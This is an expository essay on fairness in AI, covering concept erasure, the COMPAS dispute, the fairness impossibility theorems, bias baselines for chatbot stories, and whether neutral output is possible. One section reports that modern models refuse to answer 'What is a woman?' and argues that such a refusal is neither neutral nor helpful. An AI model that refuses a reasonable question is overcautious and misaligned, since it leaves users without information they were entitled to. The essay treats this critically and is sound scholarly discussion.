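Information about sex and race is sometimes necessary for a good answer. A doctor who asks about sudden abdominal pain needs different advice if the patient could be pregnant, and some rashes look different on dark skin. The edit by Bolukbasi and colleagues deliberately spared words with a gendered definition, and it preserved the analogy between ovarian cancer in women and prostate cancer in men. A method that erased gender from every representation would erase it from those words too.

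He and colleagues measured how erasure can reduce diagnostic accuracy, though with image models and a different trait. They used 19,237 chest X-rays to detect collapsed lungs while trying to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE was applied, linear classifiers detected collapsed lungs less accurately, yet predictors could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Instead equalizing the average representations of images with and without tubes within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost accuracy. This method leaves the overall association between tubes and collapsed lungs in place, so it suits a developer who considers that association acceptable.

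Translation depends on gender too. "My cousin said she was tired" requires "prima" in Spanish, and a translator without the information in "she" would have to guess between "prima" and "primo". Bolukbasi and colleagues worked only on English and left languages with grammatical gender to future research. Removing a grammatical concept can make a model much worse at predicting text. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's average prediction penalty rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions had almost no effect. Gender matters in fewer sentences than parts of speech do, so erasing it should do less harm overall, but the errors would be concentrated in sentences about people.

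Recognising discrimination also requires information about groups. If someone complains that a manager promoted four men and passed over four better-qualified women, a model that cannot distinguish the men from the women cannot detect the pattern.

How much accuracy a model loses when a concept is erased depends on the model and the method. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender reduced the accuracy of job predictions less with representations from DeepSeek LLM 7B than with those from BERT, probably because the newer model represented gender and occupation more separately. The loss was smallest when their method also had the correct job labels and could protect the information needed to predict them. A general-purpose chatbot has no single task for which to protect information. A company can apply an edit while the model screens résumés and switch it off for medical questions, but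 many conversations don't fit into one category. A user might ask for help with a job application and mention in the next message that she is pregnant and wants to know her rights.

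## Why measures of fairness cannot all be met at once

Even someone who controls a model and every use of it has to decide which differences between groups are unfair. A 2016 dispute over a program called COMPAS made this problem famous, because each side used a defensible measure of fairness and they reached opposite conclusions. COMPAS estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, using a questionnaire that does not ask about race. It is not a language model, and many American courts use its scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.

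### The dispute over COMPAS

The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked public records to see which of them police had arrested again within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated anything above 4 as "higher risk". The table shows ProPublica's results from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, with the first and last rows calculated from its counts.

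| Measure | What it means | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all defendants who were rearrested | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share labelled higher risk, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share labelled low risk, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share rearrested, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |
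| Selection rate | Share of all defendants labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, "unequivocally rejects" this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It pointed out that black and white defendants with a higher-risk label reoffended at about the same rate. Other researchers defended COMPAS on the grounds that its scores were calibrated. Scores are calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. A stricter definition also requires the rate to match the score, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 reoffend.

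Both sides were right about the numbers. The PPV matters to a judge deciding how far to trust a label, while the FPR matters to a defendant who would not reoffend and wants to avoid jail. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed how a difference in FPR could affect sentences. If a higher-risk label added a year to a defendant's sentence, then among defendants who would not be rearrested, black defendants would serve about 11 weeks more, on average, than white defendants. Differences in criminal history don't fully explain the gap. Among people who were not rearrested, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

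*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important mistake in ProPublica's two-year data, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate. But the conflict between the measures does not depend on them.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova explained the conflict with a short equation. Take a group with base rate p. The people whom a tool correctly flags as high risk make up a fraction p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and those it wrongly flags make up (1 − p) × FPR. The PPV is the correct share of all flags, so the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is:

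(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Rearranging this gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates cannot be equal. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
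| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

The flags are equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. The tool also flags 50% of the first group and 20% of the second.

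According to the equation, if white defendants had kept their PPV and FNR but had the base rate of black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 38% instead of 23%. The actual false positive rate for black defendants was 45%, so the difference in base rates accounts for most of the COMPAS gap.

A developer can choose which measure to leave unequal. Chouldechova calculated that if black and white defendants had the same positive predictive value (PPV, the share of people labelled higher-risk who reoffend), giving them the same false positive rate would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders, up from 28%. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to accept unequal PPVs, for example by setting a different cutoff for each group. A higher-risk label would then indicate a different likelihood of reoffending depending on the defendant's race.

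### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that state a probability, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, in the strict sense.
- People who will reoffend get the same average score in both groups.
- People who won't reoffend get the same average score in both groups.

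The last two conditions are versions of equal false negative and false positive rates. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict every outcome perfectly.

The proof takes a few lines. Call the average score y for people who will reoffend and x for people who won't. If the scores are calibrated, their average over the whole group must equal the base rate p, because the people with each score reoffend at exactly that rate. Therefore:

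p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which rearranges to:

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The last two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold in both only when y = 1 and x = 0, meaning that every reoffender gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0. Calibration also conflicts with equal average scores. Calibrated scores average p, as the first step shows, so groups with different base rates must have different averages.

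When base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. One way to meet them is to give everybody the same score, which is useless for telling people apart. The yes-or-no labels in Chouldechova's equation allow one more exception. A tool that never wrongly flags anyone has a PPV of 1 and an FPR of 0 in every group, and it can also have equal false negative rates even if it misses some reoffenders.

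Both results hold however the predictions are made, whether by a questionnaire, a language model that predicts who will repay a loan, or a human judge. Replacing the program with a person therefore doesn't remove the conflict.

### Where unequal base rates come from

Discrimination can distort the measurement of base rates. ProPublica counted someone as a reoffender only after a new arrest, and the police fail to identify many offenders. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, but the police arrest 300 of them in one and 200 in the other, where they patrol less. The recorded base rates are 30% and 20%, although the true rate is 40% in both.

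A program trained on these records would learn that people from the first neighbourhood are riskier. An audit could miss the problem because it would use the same records. It would count a correct warning about an uncaught reoffender as a false positive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a partial remedy of using only arrests for violent crime, where researchers think policing distorts the data less.

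Discrimination can also make the true base rates unequal, as at Fazelpour and Danks's university, where racism held some students back. Black Americans have less wealth and lower incomes on average than white Americans, partly because of past discrimination, so an accurate program may predict that fewer of them will repay a loan. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that a bank that acts on this prediction compounds the earlier injustice. She counts this as a reason against acting on it, though other reasons can outweigh it.

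Base rates can differ for reasons other than discrimination. For example, some diseases are more common in one sex, and the same mathematical conflict applies to diagnostic tests for them. The theorems hold whatever the cause, but the cause may affect which measure people are willing to give up.

### Does fairness require all these measures?

Failing to meet every measure matters less if some of them have little to do with fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examined 11 proposed criteria and argued that none of them, except possibly calibration within groups, is necessary for a prediction to be fair.

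His argument uses an imaginary case. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A program reads the label, uses it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

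| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |

The program fails every criterion except calibration, even though the base rates are equal. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have chances of heads closer to 50%, which makes their flips harder to predict. Hedden concludes that since the program is plainly fair, the criteria it fails cannot be necessary for fairness.

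This is a good argument against treating unequal error rates as proof of bias, but a much weaker defence of any real program. Hedden notes that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not influence people's characteristics, and he accepts that failing a criterion may be evidence of unfairness. He also distinguishes a prediction from what people do with it. A fair prediction can be used to make an unfair decision, and the best remedy may then be to change the decision or the social conditions behind it.

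Some critics think the imaginary case leaves out what matters. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply by Hertweck and three colleagues, who argue that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several related views, including Lazar and Stone's argument that a model is unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. How a prediction is used also matters. A false positive harms a defendant if a higher-risk label leads to jail, but may benefit him if it leads to help with housing or addiction.

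Calibration is also too weak to guarantee fairness, as Hedden acknowledges. A bank could give every applicant the average repayment rate of their racial group as a score. The scores would be perfectly calibrated within each group, but the bank would be judging people by race alone. According to the encyclopedia, Hu adds that a score cannot be calibrated for every possible group a person belongs to unless it is perfectly accurate. For example, scores might be calibrated for black and white people, and for women and men, but not for black women. Hedden's argument removes much of the mathematical conflict only for people who agree with him about which measures matter.

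### How much room there is for near-equality

The theorems are less restrictive if small differences are acceptable. If the tool described earlier, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, is used on groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the false positive rates are 0.20 and 0.13. If the PPV in the second group falls to 0.77, its false positive rate rises to 0.16. No measure then differs between the groups by more than five percentage points.

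In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied how often this kind of compromise exists. They rounded the PPV, FPR and FNR to whole percentages and counted the combinations that were mathematically possible. Allowing differences of up to 10 points, instead of none, raised the count from 3,640 to 199,314. With a margin of 5 points, they found solutions for base rates that differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by 20.

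They also used five real datasets, including Ukrainian exam results and Taiwanese loans. For each task and each way of dividing people into groups, they searched for a list of people to select that would keep all three measures nearly equal. To imitate an imperfect model, they required 30% of the people on each list to be wrong choices. In 29 of 32 cases, a suitable list existed for at least some list lengths. One of the failures involved a German exam, where the base rates for rural and urban students were 27% and 9%. A task about travel times had an even larger gap between racial groups, but a suitable list existed, probably because the base rates were closer to 50%.

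These results show that near-equality is often possible, but not that a developer can achieve it, because the search used the true outcomes, which a real model doesn't have when it makes its predictions. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would make such a selection. Solutions also become rarer when developers consider combinations such as race and sex together, because the largest gap in base rates between these smaller groups is at least as large as the largest gap by race or sex alone, and usually larger.

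A margin of five points can also hide a serious difference. False positive rates of 2% and 7% would pass, although people in one group would be wrongly flagged three and a half times as often. People still have to decide how large a difference to allow. The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues has an approximate version, which is compatible with these findings. As the permitted differences shrink towards zero, the base rates must become nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

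### What changes with a general-purpose model

The theorems apply to a language model when it predicts something that turns out to be true or false. Much of what chatbots do, such as writing a story about a nurse, involves no such prediction and so has no false positive rate. Doan and colleagues describe four kinds of measure for large language models: how often groups appear in the output, which stereotypes the model associates with them, whether its answer changes when the group changes, and whether it performs equally well for everyone. They found no clear agreement on which definition of fairness to apply in which context.

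Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that a general-purpose model cannot meet even one of the fairness standards researchers developed for narrower programs. Despite the title, they mostly argue that fairness is intractable, meaning that no feasible amount of work would achieve it. Kleinberg and colleagues, by contrast, proved from exact definitions that certain combinations of fairness measures cannot all be met at once. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their claims "were not developed mathematically" and that new frameworks might avoid the problems they describe. They also write that conflicting measures cannot be met in real-world environments "even to an approximation", which is too strong given the results of Bell and colleagues.

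One traditional standard, **unawareness**, is that a program should not use a person's group at all. A lender can delete the gender column from a table of borrowers, but a developer cannot do the same with a training corpus. Anthis and colleagues use the example of a sentence saying that Alice grew up in Portugal and therefore had an easy time on a trip to South America. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the sentence, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that she speaks Portuguese, the language of Brazil. Models can also guess an author's age, location and gender from Reddit posts that don't state them. Deleting all such clues is possible in principle, but little useful text would remain. Outsiders also could not check the result, because developers disclose too little about their training data.

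**Fairness to the people who supply content.** Another standard for search engines and recommendation systems is to give websites or businesses a fair share of attention. The standard still applies when someone asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco, since the user may visit one. It stops being useful when someone asks how to roast coffee beans and the chatbot answers using information from websites that the user never sees. Those websites get equal attention only because none of them gets any visitors. Fairness is still possible in this case, but it needs a new standard, which could cover links or payment, for example.

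Measures of group fairness, such as equal error rates, require a defined population, a defined task and a correct answer. A court can test a risk score on defendants in its own county, but a chatbot has users all over the world who ask it to do almost anything. Lechner and colleagues proved that no useful model can guarantee equal selection rates for every possible population, which supports Anthis and colleagues on this point. The wider problem of testing every task, population and combination of groups is a practical obstacle. A company can still measure error rates when it uses a language model for one kind of decision.

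**Individual and counterfactual fairness.** Individual fairness requires a program to treat similar people similarly, so someone has to define "similar". Two applicants with the same qualifications may be similar for a job but not for a medical treatment, and no single definition would suit every conversation. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would get the same result had they belonged to another group. This is more demanding than a swap test, which changes "John" to "Mary" on a résumé and leaves the rest unchanged. If John had been born a girl, his education and career might have been different too. Working out these effects is hard for one decision, and Anthis and colleagues consider it an immense challenge for a model with countless uses.

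The fair representations approach removes information about groups from a model's internal representations, even where that information is needed, as in medical advice. Anthis and colleagues argue that a fair general-purpose model would have to change the relevant associations for each task without disturbing the others, which current methods cannot do reliably. This is a limit of existing techniques and could change.

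Even if every part of a system is fair by some measure, the whole may not be. Suppose an employer uses two screening programs, each of which passes half of the women and half of the men, and interviews only people who pass both. If the same men pass both programs, half of the men get an interview. If the two results are unrelated for women, only a quarter of the women do. The employer could find this gap by testing the complete system, but not by testing each program separately.

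Despite these limits, Anthis and colleagues want developers to share information about how people use their models, so that outside researchers can test realistic cases, and to involve the people affected in designing those tests. They doubt that artificial puzzles, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to, can establish whether a model is fair. They also suggest having AI systems generate test cases, simulate users and judge the answers, because people cannot design a detailed test for every use. These systems may share the biases they are supposed to find, so people would still need to check their work.

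## Whether any output can count as neutral

The fairness theorems do not apply to a short story, which has no error rate. Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot to "write a story about an engineer". To say whether the stories are biased, someone first has to decide how many of the engineers should be women.

### Five baselines for one request

At least five answers are defensible:

- Match the corpus, so that women appear as often as they do in the training text about engineers.
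- Match today's workforce, so that women appear as often as they work as engineers.
- Write about equal numbers of women and men.
- Match a just society, so that women appear as often as they would if nobody faced discrimination.
- Avoid gender, by leaving out names and pronouns that reveal it.

Suppose women are 20% of the engineers in the corpus and 15% of working engineers, and someone estimates that they would be 35% of engineers in a just society. The table shows how far the number of women in each set of 100 stories would be above or below each of the first four baselines.

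| What the model does | Women in 100 stories | By the corpus | By the workforce | By equal numbers | By a just society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the corpus | 20 | 0 | +5 | −30 | −15 |
| Matches the workforce | 15 | −5 | 0 | −35 | −20 |
| Writes equal numbers | 50 | +30 | +35 | 0 | +15 |
| Matches a just society | 35 | +15 | +20 | −15 | 0 |
| Avoids gender | 0 | −20 | −15 | −50 | −35 |

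If the model should avoid gender, every story in the first four rows is biased, because the model specified a gender that the prompt didn't.

Choosing a baseline requires further choices. Gadhia and colleagues compared OLMo 3's stories with American employment figures, but a reader in another country might expect different figures. Nobody can observe a just society to use as a baseline, and people who agree that women face discrimination in engineering may still disagree about how many women would choose the field without it.

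Leaving out the engineer's gender often works in English, but readers may picture a man anyway, and 100 such stories would contain no engineer whom a girl could recognise as a woman. It is harder in German, which has "Ingenieur" for a man and "Ingenieurin" for a woman.

In *The Bias Dilemma* (2022), the philosopher Oisín Deery and the data scientist Katherine Bailey discuss a real case in which baselines conflict. They cite a report that women were 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, among the largest in the United States, in 2018. Google changed its image results for "CEO" to show a higher proportion of women. The change suits someone who wants a picture for a careers leaflet, but it could mislead someone who wants to see how few women run large companies. Deery and Bailey doubt that the earlier results were an accurate sample of chief executives either.

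Even if everyone agreed on equal numbers, the count would still vary by chance. A model that chose each engineer's gender at random, with equal odds, would write about 40 to 60 women in 100 stories roughly 96% of the time, so a count of 44 would not be evidence of bias. A user who asks for only one story cannot tell which baseline the model follows.

Counts also don't show what the characters do. Thema Monroe-White and her team had language models from several companies write 500,000 stories about students, workers and relationships, according to the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *AI is not neutral*. Characters with names associated with white people more often led or rescued others, while characters with other names more often needed help. In one story, a student named John helps Maria, who has moved from Mexico and is struggling with Spanish. A model could write stories about 50 female engineers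 and still have a male colleague solve the problem every time.

### Where values enter

Researchers who measure bias have often left their baseline unstated. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language technology for *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020). They found that 16% gave only a vague reason for the research or none, and that 32% had no apparent moral motivation, often focusing on system performance instead. Some papers measured something other than the harm they described. Thirty mentioned the unfair distribution of things like jobs or credit, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

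Blodgett and colleagues call the analysis of bias "an inherently normative process", because it requires judging some behaviour good and some harmful. They ask researchers to explain what is harmful, to whom and why. For the engineer stories, that explanation would affect the choice of baseline. Someone who worries that girls will conclude engineering is not for them has a reason to prefer equal numbers of women and men, while someone who worries that school leavers will get a false picture of the profession has a reason to match the workforce. The survey shows that researchers often skipped this step, but the claim that every baseline depends on values needs a separate argument.

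One such argument is that even a researcher who wants only to match the facts has to decide how far to trust measurements of people. Computer scientists have named two rival assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", measurements such as exam scores reflect people's real qualities. Under "we're all equal", groups are alike in those qualities, so a gap in scores comes from the exam or from how society treats people.

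Suppose one group of applicants to an engineering course averages 70 in an exam and another averages 60. Under the assumption "what you see is what you get", an applicant with 70 from the higher-scoring group is better than one with 65 from the lower-scoring group. If "we're all equal" is assumed instead, the exam understates the lower-scoring group's ability by ten points. The 65 is then equivalent to 75 and the order reverses, so an admissions rule that is fair under one assumption is unfair under the other.

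People disagree about whether the scores are reliable, so the scores cannot settle the matter. Other evidence, such as how well the students do later, might settle it, so the dispute is partly factual. But some people treat groups as equal for moral reasons. They accept that the gap in preparation may be real, but think that a bad neighbourhood school should not count against an applicant.

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that values also enter through the method, however good the data. She asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no selfish motives could build a decision-making program without values. Data alone never determine a prediction, she argues, because any finite set of observations fits many possible patterns. A program needs another assumption to choose between them, such as a preference for simple patterns.

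Defenders of value-free science reply that such assumptions can serve the search for truth alone. Johnson answers with the example of the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for women and men because the trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been taking almost twice as much as they should, and that many still had enough in their bodies the next morning to make driving dangerous. Treating all patients alike was simpler, but researchers had a male patient in mind. Johnson concludes that a preference for simplicity can carry a society's values into a scientific result.

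Johnson also argues that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. A program that detects people can be wrong a quarter of the time if it switches on office lights, but not if it steers a car. One reply is that a program could report probabilities and leave the decision to people. Johnson doubts that this helps much, since scores from programs like COMPAS influence judges. Reporting probabilities helps even less with a chatbot, because someone who asks for a story about an engineer wants a specific character, not a probability that the engineer is a woman. The developer therefore has to decide how the chatbot picks the engineer's gender.

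Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, replies to Johnson and calls some of these arguments "too quick". A designer may choose a method because it predicts better, and that reason is still about evidence, even if the designer's values led to the project. But Sterkenburg thinks that putting such reasons into practice inevitably brings in value judgments. The Ambien case supports both. Ignoring women's metabolism was a factual mistake that better trials could have exposed, but social attitudes may explain why nobody corrected it for 20 years.

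This exchange has only limited bearing on the engineer stories. Arguments about prediction can establish that a model has learned its corpus well, but not that a story should match the corpus, because the person who asked for the story did not ask for a prediction.

### The bias dilemma

Deery and Bailey argue that developers pay a moral price whether they remove bias or leave it in. Their argument has five steps:

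1. A model trained on representative text accurately reflects how people use language.
2. People use language in sexist and racist ways, so an accurate model will produce some sexist and racist output.
3. Leaving the bias in can spread it. The output may reach far more people than the original text did, and some of it may enter the training corpora of later models.
4. Removing the bias makes the model less accurate, and can hide information that people need in order to recognise an injustice.
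5. Developers therefore have to weigh the two costs for each use of a model.

Deery and Bailey illustrate the harm that removal can do with an imaginary camera that automatically blurs anything immoral. It would spare viewers the sight of a robbery but also hide the robber's face from the police. Live captioning software likewise has to include a politician's sexist remark, or deaf viewers cannot hold the politician to account.

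Deery and Bailey give the example "A proper wife should be as obedient as a slave." A transcription program must write this sentence down if someone says it, and a translation program must translate it, but a chatbot should never give it as its own answer to a question about how wives should behave. For this reason, Deery and Bailey generally prefer to control what each product outputs rather than try to remove bias from the underlying model.

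One objection to the first step is that real corpora are not representative. Bender and colleagues pointed out that the web leaves out many people, so a model trained on it may be inaccurate as well as prejudiced. Deery and Bailey agree that there is no dilemma if a model is inaccurate, but they add that perfect sampling would not remove the problem. Even if a corpus contained everything anyone had ever said or written, "she" would still occur near "nurse" more often than "he" does, if that is how people talk.

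Accuracy about language is also different from accuracy about the world. In the invented figures above, a model that matched the corpus perfectly would still write about a higher share of women than the workforce contains. Someone who defends a model as "accurate" needs to say whether they mean accurate about language or about the world.

The fourth step seems weaker for chatbots than for captions. A model can tell a user that most engineers are men when asked, and then write a story about a female engineer. If the developer makes the corpus or a base model available, researchers can use it to study prejudice in language, so little information is lost. Much more is lost when people treat the output as evidence, as they do with a transcript, or with pictures that they take to show what chief executives look like. This fits Deery and Bailey's conclusion that developers should decide case by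 case, but it also means the choice will often be easier than the word "dilemma" suggests.

### "What is a woman?"

A model can also decline to answer. In *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, an article for the Oxford Internet Institute, Hafner (2025) writes that early models answered "What is a woman?" with misogynistic stereotypes, while modern ones refuse to answer. The article gives no figures and does not say which models refused, so it is weak evidence of how common refusals are.

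When a model refuses to define "woman", it avoids insulting anyone and does not take sides on the definition. But the refusal is unlikely to seem neutral to people on either side. Someone who thinks a woman is an adult human female may think the model is evading a plain fact, and someone who thinks trans women are women may think it is failing to acknowledge them. A model could instead describe the main views and the reasons for each, which would be more useful to a student. Its developer would still have to decide which views to include and how much space to give each.

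The study behind the article, *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025), measured associations between words, not refusals. It tested 16 models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Mistral. Each model was given openings such as "The person who has testosterone is", and the study recorded the probability of continuations such as "a man", "a woman" and "nonbinary". For comparison, it also recorded the probability of 47 unrelated nouns. Llama and Mistral often gave words such as "nonbinary" and "genderqueer" a lower probability than "windshield" or "pepperoni". Larger models linked gender more strongly to sex characteristics.

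Whether this is bias depends on the baseline. Most people with high testosterone are men, so "a man" is a good guess if the aim is to match the population. Hafner and colleagues object that the association excludes others, such as a woman whose testosterone is high because of polycystic ovary syndrome. A low probability for "nonbinary" may partly reflect how rarely the word appears in text, but it is harder to explain why a model should assign a higher probability to "pepperoni" than to "nonbinary".

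The researchers also tested 110 words for illnesses and found that most models associated transgender and gender-diverse people with mental illness. One source of this association may be medical manuals, which classified gender variance as a disorder for much of the 20th century.

Hafner and colleagues criticise earlier debiasing work on similar grounds. They argue that Bolukbasi and colleagues reduced gender to anatomy by keeping the link between "she" and ovarian cancer, which a doctor might want a model to preserve. They also cite a survey of 176 papers on gender bias in language technology, more than 93% of which treated gender as binary. The five baselines above do the same. A developer who wanted "equal numbers" to include non-binary engineers would have to decide whether equal means a third each or closer to each group's share of the population.

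### When the default is a position

Feminist and critical-race scholars argue that a seemingly neutral viewpoint is often that of a dominant group. In 1988, the feminist theorist Donna Haraway called the claim to see everything from nowhere the "God trick". Waseem, Lulz and colleagues (2021) apply her argument to language technology in *Disembodied Machine Learning*. The people who choose the data, label it and design the model each see language from a particular social position. Calling the result objective leaves those positions in place and makes them harder to question.

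Their example is a program that treats every use of the n-word as abuse. This rule ignores the meanings that the word has among African Americans, though it may look neutral. The labels used to train such programs can also depend on what the labellers have been told. Blodgett and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues in which people were less likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive after being told about possible differences in dialect.

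Waseem and colleagues conclude that the search for a bias-free model is pointless and that debiasing can correct only a fraction of biases, though they do not measure how large a fraction. The experiment by Sap and colleagues suggests some reason for hope, because the labellers who knew about dialect were probably better placed to judge the tweets. If so, some perspectives are better than others for a given task, even if none is neutral.

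*A phenomenology of whiteness* (Ahmed, 2007) examines how a default feels to people who do not fit it. It uses phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, to describe living in a white world in a body that is not white. Ahmed calls whiteness "an ongoing and unfinished history" that points bodies in certain directions, affecting how they take up space and what they can do. She describes it as a habit that people stop noticing because it has become the background to what they do, though they notice when someone arrives who does not fit. The paper is not about AI.

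In *Vithetens fenomenologi*, a Swedish translation of the paper, Ahmed writes that any project to challenge categories that privilege has made invisible is bound to become part of what it criticises. She suggests that one might expect these projects to fail and treat the failures as productive, although it is easy to get stuck in that position. *Minding the Gap* argues that Ahmed and several other philosophers merge whiteness with white people by imagining a white person as simply an embodiment of whiteness.

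*On the Origins of Bias in NLP through the Lens of the Jim Code* (2023) uses the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's term "the New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce existing inequalities while people promote them as more objective than the discriminatory systems of the past. The name alludes to the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the American South. The danger is plausible because many people trust software to be impartial. In a 2018 survey that Johnson cites, 40% of respondents thought that programs could make decisions free of human bias.

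A program's task can also favour one side. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) discusses software that landlords use to screen tenants. Landlords can learn about a tenant's evictions, arrests and credit, but tenants have no comparable tool for finding out whether a landlord evicts people unfairly. Even if the software treated Black and white tenants alike, it would still serve landlords. A swap test on tenants would not reveal this, because it only compares how the software treats different tenants and does not examine the choice to screen tenants rather than landlords.

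These arguments are convincing against the claim that a product has no viewpoint because its developer did not intend one. They do not show that all viewpoints are equally good, and the critics do not think so. Deery and Bailey recount how the developers of Kodak film matched skin tones to a picture of a white model, so darker skin came out badly. Few white photographers had reason to notice this default, but anyone who compared the photographs with the people in them could see the fault. A film that showed more skin tones properly would have been better, even if it was not perfect.

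### Comparisons that survive the disagreement

"Less biased" can have a clear meaning even if "unbiased" does not. Suppose a model makes 2 of the 100 engineers women, and its developer raises the number to 15. This is an improvement by all four numerical baselines, because 15 is closer than 2 to each of 15, 20, 35 and 50. A reduction from 90 to 50 would also be an improvement by all four. But between 15 and 50, any change moves the number closer to one baseline and further from another. Someone who wants the stories to avoid gender would consider none of these changes an improvement or a loss.

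Some outputs are wrong by every baseline. Deery and Bailey gave Google Translate a Turkish passage that asked whether someone had met John's brother and said that he was a nurse. The English version read, "Did you meet John's brother? She is a nurse." Recognizing this mistake doesn't require a theory of justice or a figure for the share of nurses who are women. The mistake is also sexist, because the program apparently relied on a stereotype even though the passage had already identified the nurse as a man.

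The standard is even clearer for decisions about real people. Suppose the engineer is a job applicant instead of a character, and a swap test shows that the model recommends a man but not a woman with the same résumé. The employer does not have to know how many engineers are women, or how many should be, to conclude that the model treated the woman unfairly. Orchestras use the same standard when they audition musicians behind a screen so that the panel cannot tell their sex.

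Equal treatment is a value, but people with very different politics share it, and many countries have written it into employment law. Some people would depart from it in some cases, giving a disadvantaged group an advantage to make up for discrimination that has already affected applicants' résumés. But they too rely on equal treatment, because the wrong they want to remedy is unequal treatment.

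The standard can help even with fiction. A researcher could ask for stories about "a female engineer" and "a male engineer", then compare how often each solves the problem and how often a colleague has to step in. The comparison would show whether the model writes about women as less competent, which few people would defend as neutral. It would not settle how many engineers should be women when the request leaves gender open.

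Hard cases don't turn the easy ones into matters of taste. People can disagree about when dusk becomes night and still agree that it is dark at midnight. It can be hard to decide when a program should reproduce a slur, since captions must sometimes include one, and some groups use words among themselves that would be insults from anyone else. But it is still unacceptable for a chatbot to answer a request for a story by calling the user a slur. If slurs are common in its corpus, that answer might match the corpus well, but most people would then reject the corpus as a standard rather than accept the insult.

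In *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models*, Poibeau argues that there is no neutral norm, because language is full of opinions and preferences that nobody can make objective. Debiasing therefore always reflects a point of view. He notes that people in different countries disagree about whether an association between gender and a profession is a bias at all. He still wants developers to eliminate biases that break legal or ethical limits, and perhaps only weaken those that reflect opinion. People will disagree about some of these limits, but his position does not require treating racist abuse as just another opinion.

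### Impossible, or only unspecified?

If a neutral output is one that nobody could reasonably call biased, the five baselines show there is no neutral way to write the 100 stories. Better data would not help, because the disagreement is about what the stories should match. A stronger model could follow any one baseline more closely, but not all five at once.

People often use "neutral" in a narrower sense, though. A football referee is neutral if she applies the rules the same way to both teams, even though people chose the rules and some rules suit one style of play. A hiring model can be neutral between women and men in this sense if changing the name on a résumé never changes the decision, which an employer can test. Johnson's arguments, and those of Waseem and colleagues, are good reasons to think that somebody chose the rule, but they are not evidence that a model breaks it.

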